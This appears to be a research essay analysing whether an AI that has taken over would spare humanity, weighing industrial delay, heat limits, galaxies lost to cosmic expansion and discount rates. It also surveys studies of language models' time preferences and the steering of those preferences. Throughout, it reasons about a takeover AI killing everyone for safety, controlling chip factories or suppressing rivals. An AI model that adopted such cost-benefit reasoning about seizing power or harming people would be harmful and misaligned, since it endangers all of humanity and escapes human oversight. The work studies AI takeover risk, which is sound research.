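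Ramsey's argument requires several owners with secure property and a lot of time. He noted that reaching equilibrium might take centuries. If a single AI has already taken everything, no thriftier competitor remains to outgrow it. Rapid growth can also make investing worthwhile even for an impatient AI. If industry doubles every year, as Binder estimates a fully automated economy could, capital grows at a continuous rate of about 69% a year. An AI with a discount rate of 30% would still do better to keep investing, so in the early years it might look much like a patient one.

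Greenblatt suggests that most kinds of impatience would make an AI less interested in seizing power, especially if much of the value would have faded by the time it succeeded, and more willing to accept a deal from people. This ought to screen out many AIs with very high discount rates before any takeover, but few of those just above Greenblatt's threshold. At a discount rate of 0.0012% a year, a five-year takeover would reduce the value an AI expected by only about 0.006%.

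### What current models choose

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the later amount that a model valued as much as $1,000 now, then fitted discount curves to these estimates. A hyperbolic curve fit GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve did not. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale.

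The study takes this as a sign that larger models put considerable weight on the future. That inference is only partly convincing, because although a hyperbolic curve flattens at long delays, the weight it gives the future also depends on the discount rate, k. The shape also doesn't show that a model would break its plans, because every choice included an immediate option. The main analysis also excluded models whose answers produced no consistent curve.

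*EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in a month, six months, a year or five years, then estimated the interest rate that best explained each model's answers. Each model answered each question 20 times, with the order of the options reversed in half of the repetitions. The rates ranged from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models tended to be more consistent but not always more patient. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate, for example, was 11.3%. Giving the user any of 36 names hardly changed the results for the six models tested this way.

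Other methods give quite different results. *LLM economicus?* found that every model it tested discounted money more steeply than people do. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the reverse when they gave models a 27-question survey that psychologists use to measure k. Gemini and Claude both had a k of 0.0016 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, a sum loses half its value when it is delayed by 625 days for the models and by 77 days for people.

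The apparent patience disappeared when the researchers searched for the exact sum that would make Qwen3-4B, a small model, wait. Without written reasoning, its average k was 0.076, far higher than the human figure. With written reasoning, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and it cited inflation as a concern at a smaller sum. When the researchers had it play a heroin user, it preferred $47 today to $924 in 160 days but waited for $925, giving nearly the same reasons for both answers.

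The team also tested whether models understand deadlines. It offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some versions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the first option could meet. About half the time, Qwen3-4B picked the option that would arrive too late. Only frontier models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that most models' choices did not follow the expected pattern, in which a bigger premium makes waiting more attractive and a longer delay makes it less so.

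Researchers can also shift these preferences quite easily. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, compared Qwen3's internal activity on short-term and long-term answers to 400 questions, then added or subtracted the difference while the model answered new questions about money. On average, the unmodified model required about 2.7 times as much money to wait. Pushing it toward the short term raised this to 8.3 times, and toward the long term lowered it to 1.1 times. For a delay of ten years, the two settings differed by a factor of more than 56.

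A random push of the same size had smaller and less consistent effects, so the direction is related to time. Mráz and Shenk caution that it may also represent related ideas such as urgency or abstraction, and the strongest pushes were large compared with the model's normal activity. Still, a fairly simple change could make the same model act patient or impatient, which counts against the idea that a given level of intelligence comes with a particular discount rate.

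This evidence is a weak guide to what an AI would want after a takeover. Ramsey's distinction applies directly to the money questions, because a model that knows about savings accounts should ask for roughly the market return before it waits, whatever its own time preference, if it has one. In *EconEvals*, the model was also choosing for somebody else. The study leaves open whether its interest rates carry over to other settings, and a future AI's goals may have nothing to do with money.

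The measurements are also too coarse. *EconEvals* fitted interest rates in steps of 0.1% a year, which is about 80 times the rate at which a month's delay reduces value by one part in a million. A model could score zero on this test and still be impatient enough, by Greenblatt's standard, for the delay to outweigh a slight wish to keep people alive.

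## Why sparing Earth mainly costs time

How much an impatient AI would mind sparing Earth depends on how long sparing it would delay the AI's plans. Most of that delay would come from holding back industry on Earth, and very little from giving up the planet's material.

### Earth's matter and Earth's industry

An AI could build a Dyson swarm without using Earth, even though Earth has about half of the rocky mass in the inner solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg's design uses half of Mercury, which is less than 3% of Earth's mass, and even this is more than a swarm would need. Spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, that much iron would form a sheet half a millimetre thick (3.92 kilograms per square metre). They think a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, on a stiffer frame, is more likely. Drescher estimates that such a swarm would need about 10²¹ kilograms, less than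 half the mass of the asteroid belt.

Earth also takes much more energy per kilogram to take apart than Mercury does. Pulling Mercury apart completely against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. Earth has 18 times the mass but needs nearly 140 times the energy, which is seven to eight times as much per kilogram. Early on, an AI would therefore have little reason to dig below Earth's crust. It might eventually want the deeper matter, perhaps for computers, but by then it would have a swarm to power the work and many other planets to choose from.

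Only Earth has working industry, along with the air, water and ores that the industry runs on. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi suggests that an indifferent AI might do best by turning the whole planet into a factory for space probes, which would probably make Earth uninhabitable. An AI that spared Earth could build the same kind of industry somewhere else, such as Mars, but it would have that industry later.

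### From a smaller start to a delay

Suppose an AI's industry doubles in size every T. If the AI uses Earth without restraint, it begins its expansion with some stock of machines and power stations. If it spares Earth, it begins with only a fraction q of that stock. It then needs log₂(1/q) extra doublings to reach the size at which the unrestrained AI began, and each of them takes T:

delay = T × log₂(1/q)

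The formula doesn't include the final size, so the AI's delay is the same whether the milestone is a thousand factories or a complete swarm.

A tenfold smaller start costs 3.3 doublings, or about 23 days if T is a week. The delay for other values is:

| Starting stock that remains | T = 1 week | T = 1 month | T = 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 day | 5 days | 8 weeks |
| 50% | 1 week | 1 month | 1 year |
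| 10% | 23 days | 3.3 months | 3.3 years |
| 0.1% | 10 weeks | 10 months | 10 years |

The delay depends more on the doubling time T than on the starting stock q. The true delay will be 3.3 doublings longer than expected if q is overestimated by a factor of ten, but ten times as long as expected if T is underestimated by the same factor.

Sparing Earth could slow the AI in two other ways. It might have to do some of its growing in a place where industry doubles more slowly. If n doublings take T′ each instead of T, the delay is n × (T′ − T). Or it might have to stop growing for a while, perhaps to move people out of danger, which would delay it by the length of the pause. If all three delays apply, the total delay is their sum.

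Estimates of T range from days to a year. Binder's figure of roughly a year assumes existing production methods. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4: Cheap Power* (2026), Binder asks how much faster the energy supply could grow if engineers designed it to reproduce quickly. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last decades. Binder's design is a thin plastic film that machines roll out over the ground and staple down. It has to last only a year, since newer panels will soon outnumber it.

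With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission line, this system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Binder adds the energy that goes into the factories and the time materials spend in processing, which gives a doubling time of about 16 days. Across four versions of the design, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if every step in the supply chain involves twelve days of transport.

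This is a limit on how fast the energy supply could grow, and the rest of the economy might be slower. Binder thinks robots and computer chips could slow growth because they need long supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. But the calculation does not rule out doubling times of several days for microscopic machines that do everything in one place. *The Industrial Explosion*, a report by the research group Forethought, likewise concludes that physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks. A doubling time of one week is therefore near the fast end of the published estimates, and it depends on technology that nobody has built.

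### How much industry a living planet can hold

An AI that spared Earth could still expand there until the damage became serious, then continue growing in space. Heat is the most basic limit on its expansion on Earth.

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and a planet can shed extra heat only by getting warmer and radiating more. Balbi and Lingam (2024) model how long Earth-like planets could stay habitable under exponential growth in energy use, and they treat this waste heat as unavoidable under the laws of thermodynamics. Overheating is centuries away if energy use grows 1% a year, but it arrives within weeks if industry doubles every few days.

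Drescher calculates the limit from the sunlight reaching Earth, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. The power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so radiating 1% more power requires a temperature about 0.25% higher. Earth's average temperature is 288 kelvin, so adding 1% of incoming sunlight as waste heat would warm the planet by about 0.7 degrees. Humanity now uses about 1.8 × 10¹³ watts, so limiting waste heat to that 1% allows about 94 times present energy use, or 6.6 doublings.

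The figure of 0.7 degrees is too low. Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it, so the waste heat would be more than 1% of what the planet absorbs. Warming also puts more water vapour into the air and melts ice, both of which cause further warming. The waste heat would average 3.3 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, a little less than the effect of doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. Climate scientists' central estimate is that such a doubling would eventually cause about three degrees of warming, so the AI's waste heat would probably cause around two and a half. That would do a lot of harm but leave the planet habitable.

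A fast-growing AI could also exceed the limit briefly, because oceans warm slowly. Heating their top 70 metres by one degree takes about 10²³ joules, or two years of waste heat at the 1% level. If the AI ran at ten times the limit for two weeks and then moved the excess industry off the planet, it would release about a fifth of that energy. The air over land would heat up much faster, so this doesn't justify a long overshoot, but a short one might allow a few more doublings.

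Solar panels on the ground partly avoid the heat problem, since they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the surface anyway, but they take up land. Binder calculates that covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, and that covering a quarter of it would supply about 83 times present energy use, close to what the heat limit allows. Raw materials might run short sooner. Building enough of Binder's panels to supply five or six times present energy use would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium, although seawater contains more iodine and a different design might do without caesium. Copper would not run short until panels covered most of the land.

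An AI that wanted a great deal of energy would also have little reason to stay on Earth in the long run. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures, and that collectors elsewhere in the solar system could provide another billion times as much.

Suppose the AI stops expanding on Earth after 6.6 doublings, to stay within the heat limit, and does the next 6.6 in space. If industry doubles every week on Earth but every two weeks in space, the later doublings take 13.2 weeks instead of 6.6, so sparing Earth delays the AI by 6.6 weeks. These doubling times are only illustrative, because nobody knows how fast industry could double in space.

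An AI that stayed on Earth for those same doublings would end up releasing almost as much heat as the planet receives from the Sun, and the oceans would eventually boil. It couldn't keep growing there for much longer. At 1,000 kelvin, hot enough to glow red, a planet the size of Earth radiates about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, which is only 14 doublings beyond the habitable limit. Most machinery would fail well before the planet got that hot.

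Even an AI that cares nothing for Earth has to move most of its industry into space fairly soon, so sparing the planet can affect at most about 14 doublings of that industry. The AI could lose up to about 14 weeks if each doubling takes a week longer in space, or about three and a half years if each takes three months longer.

The AI would also need to start with a large enough group of machines in space. Starting from a single small factory could add 20 or more doublings. But the heat limit leaves plenty of power for launching something bigger. One per cent of the permitted 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts is about as much as humanity now uses. If a tenth of that one per cent went into the payload's motion, it could carry about 16 million tonnes a week beyond Earth's gravity. The AI would still have to build the launchers and keep their exhaust from wrecking the atmosphere.

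The formulas leave out travel time. The most fuel-efficient trip from Earth to Mercury takes about three and a half months, during which an industry that doubled weekly would double 15 times. An AI in a hurry would probably begin on the Moon or in Earth orbit and send machines to Mercury in the meantime. An AI that did not spare Earth would have to make the same trip, so travel time adds to the delay only if sparing Earth makes the machines leave later.

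### How long a swarm takes to build

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels. They assume that a tenth of the available energy goes into launching material and that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight reaching them into useful power. They also assume that each batch of material takes five years to process and place in orbit, so power rises in five-year steps at first and gradually settles into smooth exponential growth.

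Most of the 31 years is spent waiting for material to become collectors, not waiting for energy. On their figures, a kilogram of finished collector delivers about 770 watts, and a tenth of that is enough to launch another kilogram from Mercury roughly every 33 hours. Each batch of collectors can therefore launch many times its own mass before the next batch is ready, so the swarm ends up doubling every eight or nine months even though each cycle takes five years.

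If the AI could process material faster, the project would take less time. A simplified version of the model, in which every kilogram takes the same energy to launch, gives about 36 years with the original five-year cycle, about ten years with a one-year cycle, and less than two years with a one-month cycle.

Heat is an obstacle to these shorter times, and it is already a serious problem in the original plan. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that the swarm beams its power back to Mercury, where much of it turns into heat. If all of the Sun's output went there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 degrees to radiate it away, while the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000. By the paper's estimate, the launch machinery would reach its limit about two decades into the project, and the rest would take decades to millennia longer than Armstrong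 and Sandberg estimate.

The same essay suggests that the AI could avoid this problem by mining asteroids, which have weak gravity and are far enough apart to cool easily, or by making the collectors much lighter. Launching the 10²¹ kilograms that Drescher's thin-film swarm needs would take only about 0.5% of the energy needed to dismantle Mercury. If the work produced as much heat as the energy used for lifting, Mercury's surface could radiate that heat away in about four years at 2,000 kelvin. Armstrong and Sandberg's machinery is less efficient and would take several times longer.

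The heat problem is a good reason to doubt that an AI could finish a swarm in a few years using Mercury alone. It is a much weaker reason to think that sparing Earth would cause a long delay, because an AI that didn't spare Earth would also have to wait for Mercury to cool. If sparing Earth delays the start of work on Mercury by six weeks, it delays the end by about six weeks too, whether the project takes three years or three hundred. Using rock from Earth instead would not help. Taking Earth apart at the same temperature would take about 20 times as long, because it would have to radiate far more heat from only about seven times Mercury's surface area.

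### Estimates of the delay

The people who have estimated the length of the delay mostly arrive at less than a year, though they have different kinds of sparing in mind:

| Who | What the AI preserves | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | An Earth livable enough for people to survive | Nearer a month than a year |
| Greenblatt | Living people, though not necessarily the planet | Probably under a month, very likely under a year |
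| Greenblatt, replying to comments | An Earth without catastrophic damage | Under three years, probably under one |
| Matolcsi | People living freely on Earth | Surprising if over a year |

Christiano added that the delay would be only hours or days if AI advances much faster, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, although he finds their views implausible. If the AI's technology lets its industry double in hours, losing even most of the starting stock would delay it very little.

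None of these estimates is based on a published model. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, complains in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that almost nobody works out how long an AI would take to build something like a Dyson swarm. It could find only one public engineering analysis that makes explicit assumptions about what the AI can do. That analysis, Binder's work on energy, does not compare an AI that spares Earth with one that doesn't.

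According to the delay formula, if industry doubles every week, the AI could give up about 95% of its starting stock and be delayed by a month. For the same delay, it could give up 78% if industry doubles every two weeks, but only 6% if doubling takes a year. So anyone who estimates a delay of less than a month must think either that industry will double within weeks or that sparing Earth will hardly reduce the AI's early industry at all.

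Slow growth also gives the AI more time to prepare. If industry doubles once a year and the AI starts from roughly today's energy use, it would take more than six years to reach the heat limit. During that time, the AI could build factories on the Moon and elsewhere without slowing growth on Earth. By the time growth on Earth had to stop, its industry in space might be large enough to continue the expansion. A delay of several years is possible, but only if industry in space is still very small by then or grows much more slowly than industry on Earth.

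Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was more pessimistic in the comments on Matolcsi's essay. He argued that an AI that cannot turn its starting planet into the ideal base might lose a non-trivial fraction of the future. He based this on judgement and did not calculate how long the AI would have to wait. He also pointed out that every extra year gives someone more time to build a hostile rival and leaves the AI exposed to disasters such as an asteroid impact. Both risks are much smaller for an AI that controls everything on Earth and already has machines in space.

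Matolcsi gave a reason the delay could be shorter than any of these figures. Before an AI sends probes to distant galaxies, it has to be confident that they will still share its goals when they arrive, because it may never be able to correct them. If solving that problem takes a year, and building industry without ruining Earth takes only a few months longer than building it ruthlessly, the factories may be ready before the AI wants to launch, so sparing Earth would not delay the launch at all. But this depends on the AI being cautious, and an AI could use spare industrial capacity to think faster and solve the problem sooner.

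### Shelters and uploads

All of this assumes that Earth stays habitable. If the AI only wants to keep people alive, it can exceed the heat limit, which is why Greenblatt ranks shelters and uploads as a smaller sacrifice for the AI than leaving Earth intact.

An AI that chose shelters could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build them. It would then have to limit its pollution and heat while it moved everyone inside. After that, it could boil the oceans. Greenblatt expects the delay to last about as long as it takes to gather people.

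Providing the materials for shelters would delay the AI very little. If each person needs 100 tonnes of shelter, eight billion people need 800 billion tonnes. That is almost as much as all the buildings, roads and machines that people have made so far, which weigh about a trillion tonnes. But if the stock of human-made things had grown 94-fold, along with energy use, by the time the AI built the shelters, they would take less than 1% of it. With a doubling time of one week, the AI could replace that much in about two hours. Building the shelters late, just before conditions outside become dangerous, therefore keeps the delay short. Moving eight billion people safely is much harder to speed up, especially if they resist.

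Storing uploads would take almost no resources. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that 100 terabytes could record the connections in a human brain, and that a diamond made from two kinds of carbon atom could store 5 × 10²² bits per gram. At that density, records of everyone alive would weigh about 130 grams. Running the uploads as conscious people would take computers and power, but the AI could wait until it had plenty of both.

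Uploading people may not be much faster than sheltering them, because the AI still has to reach everyone and scan their brains before they die. Greenblatt's notes suggest that the AI might give up about a thousandth as much by uploading people as by leaving Earth intact. In the discussion that followed, Greenblatt said it would give up barely less than by keeping people physically alive, with a difference of anywhere from nothing to a factor of a thousand. Greenblatt also counts uploading as death if it happens without a person's consent and the person would still object after thinking it over. Getting informed consent from billions of people could take longer than scanning them.

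The order could even reverse. A shelter is just a sealed building with food, air and power, but nobody yet knows how to scan a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. If an AI's factories would make the planet unlivable before the AI learned to do this, it would have to wait for the technology or put people in shelters anyway.

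## What a delay costs an agent that does not discount

When sparing Earth delays an AI that has no time preference, the AI loses only what the delay permanently prevents it from getting. Some galaxies move out of reach while it waits, and something might destroy it before it gets started. Unless the AI is extremely unlikely to be destroyed during the delay, that risk accounts for far more of its expected loss than the galaxies do.

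### Galaxies moving out of reach

Gravity holds galaxies together in groups, but the space between the groups is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. A probe sent to a group that is too far away makes progress at first, but the gap eventually grows faster than the probe can cross it. Even light leaving Earth today will only reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years, a boundary cosmologists call the event horizon. Telescopes can see many galaxies beyond it because the light now arriving from them set out billions of years ago. According to a chapter of the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a famous photograph of very distant objects, have already crossed the horizon.

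In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates how quickly the reachable region shrinks. Its radius is about 16.5 billion light years and falls by about one light year with each year of waiting. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the region loses about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion of its volume each year, or roughly one part in five billion. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, so about three pass out of reach every year.

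Slower probes lose almost the same proportion. At half the speed of light, a probe can reach only half as far, but that distance also shrinks half as fast. Ord finds that the proportions barely change for any speed above 2% of the speed of light. Scaling his yearly figure gives the shorter delays below:

| Delay | Part of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 in 1.8 trillion |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion |
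| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| 5 years | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 |
| 50 million years | 1 in 100 |
| 1 billion years | about 1 in 5 |

This fits Greenblatt's estimate, in the Redwood Research notes, that keeping people alive would probably take well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. He expects a delay of less than a year, and a five-year delay would lose a billionth. His figure for keeping people only as uploads, about a trillionth, corresponds to a delay of less than two days, so the AI would have to scan eight billion people with hardly any interruption to its growth.

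In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in a hundred million, which is 50 times Ord's figure. The estimate is higher because Matolcsi allows for aliens who might be expanding toward us and could claim resources before the AI reaches them. Matolcsi thinks the nearest such aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, some would already have taken Earth.

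Even that ceiling could be a little low. Suppose aliens set out from 100 million light years away in every direction, at the same time as the AI, and everyone travels at nearly the speed of light. They would meet the AI halfway, 50 million light years from Earth. If the AI left a year later, that border would be half a light year closer to Earth, and the AI would lose about three parts in a hundred million of its territory. But 100 million light years is the shortest distance Matolcsi thinks likely, and if the aliens were a billion light years away, the loss would be ten times smaller.

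In all these cases, the AI loses far more from a delay than from giving up matter near home. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. If the AI gave up the Solar System forever, it would lose about one star, as much as it would lose by waiting less than a thousandth of a second. A year's delay is equivalent to giving up at least 200 billion solar systems. If aliens surrounded the AI as closely as in the example above, it would own far fewer stars, but it would still lose at least several hundred thousand times as much from a year's delay as from giving up the Solar System.

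Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits. Ord points out that less than 0.1% of the mass of stars will ever leave them as starlight, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. An AI that could get energy from black holes this way would lose very little from a year of starlight, but one that could use only starlight would lose more. The Sun has roughly five billion years of steady burning left, so for the second AI a year's delay wastes about one part in five billion of what remains, which roughly doubles the total loss from the delay.

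These losses are for an AI with a linear goal. An AI whose value follows the smoothly saturating curve, and which has ten times as many resources as its scale of appetite, would lose about one part in ten trillion of its total value to a year's delay. An AI that would be content with the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with ours, would lose no galaxies it cares about.

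The numbers also depend on the standard model of cosmology, which assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Ord explains that if the expansion eventually stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a probe could reach, so the AI would have much less reason to hurry. If dark energy became denser instead, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. That would give the AI a deadline, although it is probably very far off for plausible rates of increase.

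### Could a poor start cost much more?

Habryka expected an AI with a less-than-ideal starting base to lose "some non-trivial fraction of the future". Greenblatt and Matolcsi replied that the delay would be too short to cause such a loss.

Greenblatt and Matolcsi are clearly right about the cosmological numbers. The AI would have to wait 50 million years to lose 1% of the reachable universe, and 500,000 years to lose 0.01%. Nobody in the debate expects sparing Earth to delay it anywhere near that long.

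A poor base could do more lasting damage if it made the AI's probes slower. The volume they can reach grows with the cube of their speed, so probes that are 1% slower can reach about 3% less, which is a non-trivial loss. But the AI doesn't have to launch its long-distance probes from the base it builds in the first few months. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) finds that it is effective to expand nearby at lower speed first, then use the resources gained to expand far at high speed. By the time an AI following this plan launched its fastest probes, it would have far more industry in space than it ever had on Earth.

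The agent could also wait until the probes were good enough. Ord notes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes them faster by even one part in five billion. Because the volume they can reach grows with the cube of their speed, a third of that improvement would be enough.

Habryka's other argument, about rivals and disasters, is better. He granted that an AI already able to guarantee its victory might not lose very much by sparing people, though he still thought it would lose too much for sparing them to be worthwhile. He said much of the loss comes from what could threaten that victory during the wait.

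### The risk of waiting

Suppose that until the AI has expanded, it has a 0.1% chance per year of losing everything. Waiting an extra month reduces its expected future by about 8 parts in 100,000, which is about five million times the share of galaxies it loses in that month.

The two losses would be equal only if the annual risk were about one in five billion, and very few dangers are that unlikely. An asteroid like the one that killed off the dinosaurs hits Earth roughly once every 100 million years. If such an impact would destroy the AI, the expected loss from that risk alone would be about 50 times as large as the loss of galaxies.

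One reply is that the AI can make itself safe first. It would face some danger in its first months of power whether or not it spared Earth, so only the risk that sparing Earth adds should count. Most of the delay would come later, when the AI would otherwise be growing beyond what a habitable planet allows. By then it could have copies of itself on the Moon and elsewhere, so a single asteroid could no longer destroy it. If these precautions reduced the annual risk to one in a billion, a month's delay would add a risk of about 8 in 100 billion, which is only about five times the share of galaxies lost through the delay.

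Some dangers would remain after the AI expanded. For example, its goals could slowly change as it rewrote itself, and this could happen in its distant colonies too. Starting a month later would barely increase this risk. The delay adds significant risk only from dangers that expansion would remove.

Sparing people also creates a risk that outlasts the delay, because they could later build a rival. Christiano argued that even a moderately advanced civilization, using much less than a trillionth of its resources, could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity well below one in a billion. For a patient AI, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is as bad as a five-year delay. So even if Christiano is right, the remaining threat from people could matter more than the galaxies lost while sparing them. It would matter less if "serious trouble" usually meant a setback rather than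 total defeat.

Matolcsi accepted that a takeover could be very violent while the AI made sure that nobody could build a rival AI, but he did not see how hunting down everyone in Argentina would help. The AI would mainly have to control chip factories, data centres and the people able to use them, which it could do while leaving most of humanity alive. However, it would then have to keep watching for rivals, which would be unnecessary if it killed everyone.

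### Safety before speed

In the 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom examined the same trade-off for people who want as many good lives as possible and don't care when those lives take place. He estimated that if future people could live as software, each century of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies would mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to change the start date by more than years or decades. He therefore concluded that raising the chance of ever settling space by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

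In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) similarly argues that the proportion of humanity's future lost each year is what matters. On his figures, one percentage point of safety is worth about 50 million years of delay.

The same calculation applies to an AI that wants paperclips instead of happy lives, if it values them in proportion to their number and does not discount. It should accept a delay of 5,000 years to improve its chance of success by one in a million, or five years to improve it by one in a billion.

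Patience removes most of an AI's motive for ruining Earth just to grow faster, but it would not stop the AI from killing everyone to make itself safer. If killing everyone made the AI safer by one part in a million, it would gain as much as it would from avoiding a 5,000-year delay.

It also gives the AI a reason to be careful about its own expansion. Ord points out that the parts of an intergalactic civilization will eventually lose contact with each other, and that their values may drift. Matolcsi thought this problem might delay the launch anyway, however fast the AI built its factories.

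### Waiting for a colder universe

Some patient AIs might have reason to wait much longer than this. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should gather its resources and then go dormant until the universe is colder. They call this *aestivation*, the word for an animal's summer dormancy, and propose it as a reason nobody has seen aliens.

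The argument uses Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase information. A computer that releases its waste heat into surroundings at temperature T needs at least kT ln 2 of energy to erase one bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the temperature therefore halves this minimum. Computers can avoid erasing bits in many calculations, but they still have to erase them to correct errors.

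The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years, it will reach its minimum temperature of around 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A computer could then erase up to 10³⁰ times as many bits with the same energy as it can today.

An AI probably couldn't get all of that gain. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that, at the lowest temperature, a civilization the size of a supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to get rid of the heat from erasing a single bit. Below about a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, errors come mainly from quantum effects, which further cooling does not reduce. The universe will reach that temperature in around 270 billion years. An AI that started computing then could still erase a few hundred million times as many bits as it could with the same energy now.

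Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a civilization has no reason to wait for the universe to cool. Landauer's formula depends on the temperature of the background radiation only if the computer sends its waste heat there, and it could use its own matter instead. For example, an engine running on the flow of heat from a hot object to a cold one can power the erasures, with the waste heat going into the cold object, until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits the computer can erase depends on how far the objects were from equilibrium at the start, so it can erase as many now as in a trillion years.

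Sandberg and colleagues accepted that ordered matter could be used to erase bits, but they expected that making it would usually take energy. Bennett and colleagues answer that the universe is already full of matter that is out of equilibrium. They argue that waiting becomes useful only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up that imbalance. This seems right for the universe today, though neither group offers a full model of computing in the far future.

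Even if the aestivation argument were correct, it would only remove the reason to use resources early. The civilization in the argument expands first and then sleeps, leaving machines to guard what it owns. It still gets more galaxies if it sets out sooner. Cooling multiplies the computing it can do in every galaxy by the same factor, so a year's delay at the start still loses one part in five billion of the total. Bennett and colleagues think the cooling background radiation gives a civilization another reason to control as much of the universe as possible, because it could use even cold, inert matter to build containers that trap some of the radiation.

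An exception is an AI that needs all the results of one enormous calculation in one place. Computers in distant galaxies would have to send their results before expansion cut them off in about 150 billion years, when the universe will still be far warmer than it eventually becomes. If waiting for a colder universe does make computing take less energy, Ord calculates that a billion galaxies might contribute no more than a single galaxy could do by itself in 500 billion years' time. Such an AI would care mostly about its own group of galaxies, which gravity will hold together anyway, so it would have very little reason to hurry.

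A dormant AI would also have no immediate use for Earth's matter. By Sandberg and colleagues' figures, converting the planet's mass into energy and using it in the coldest era would power more computing than burning the observable universe now. All the AI's other matter would gain just as much from waiting, so Earth would remain the same share of what it owns. The brightening Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in a billion years or so, and the AI could collect the matter then, still hundreds of billions of years before it planned to use it.

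## What a delay costs an agent that discounts the future

An AI with even a slight time preference would not sleep for billions of years. Each month of delay makes everything it will ever get worth a little less to it, even if no galaxy passes out of reach that month.

To calculate the loss, let v(t) be the value the AI gets per year at time t. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, measures the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve of this kind and gives every year equal weight. An AI with a constant discount rate r gives time t the weight exp(−rt), so its total is

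V = ∫ v(t) exp(−rt) dt

Suppose that sparing Earth delays the whole curve by D, and that the AI gets nothing it values while it waits. The delay multiplies the value of everything the AI gets by exp(−rD), so it loses a fraction 1 − exp(−rD) of the total. When this fraction is small, it is about rD, the discount rate times the delay.

In this result, a delay makes an AI lose the same fraction of value whether it expects to get four billion galaxies or a single star.

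| Discount rate per year | Half-life of value | Loss from a month's delay | Loss from a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 69,000 years | 0.00008% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 69 years | 0.08% | 1% |
| 10% | 7 years | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 8 months | 8% | 63% |

A patient AI loses about one part in 60 billion from a month's delay, because some galaxies move out of reach. The AI in the first row loses 50,000 times as much to discounting. The two losses would be equal only at a discount rate of about one part in five billion a year, or a half-life of 3.5 billion years.

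Time preference also changes which delays matter. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* finds that the value of shifting humanity's whole trajectory in time depends heavily on whether outside events or humanity's own progress determine when it ends. Similarly, a patient AI loses nothing from a late start if the end moves back by the same amount, but an AI that discounts at rate r still loses a fraction of about rD of the value from a delay of length D, when rD is small.

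### Greenblatt's threshold

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt sets the threshold for effective impatience at a loss of one part in a million from a month's delay. This corresponds to a discount rate of 0.0012% a year. A rate of 1% a year, which would be low for a person, is over 800 times as high.

An AI that would give up a fraction m of its total value to keep people alive will accept a delay of D years only if m is greater than rD, where r is its annual discount rate. The highest discount rate at which it spares them is therefore m/D. If m is one in a million and the delay is one day, that rate is 0.037% a year, which corresponds to a half-life of 1,900 years. Greenblatt calls a motivation above one part in a thousand large. An AI with m at one part in a thousand would accept a month's delay at rates up to 1.2% a year, but a year's delay only at rates up to 0.1%.

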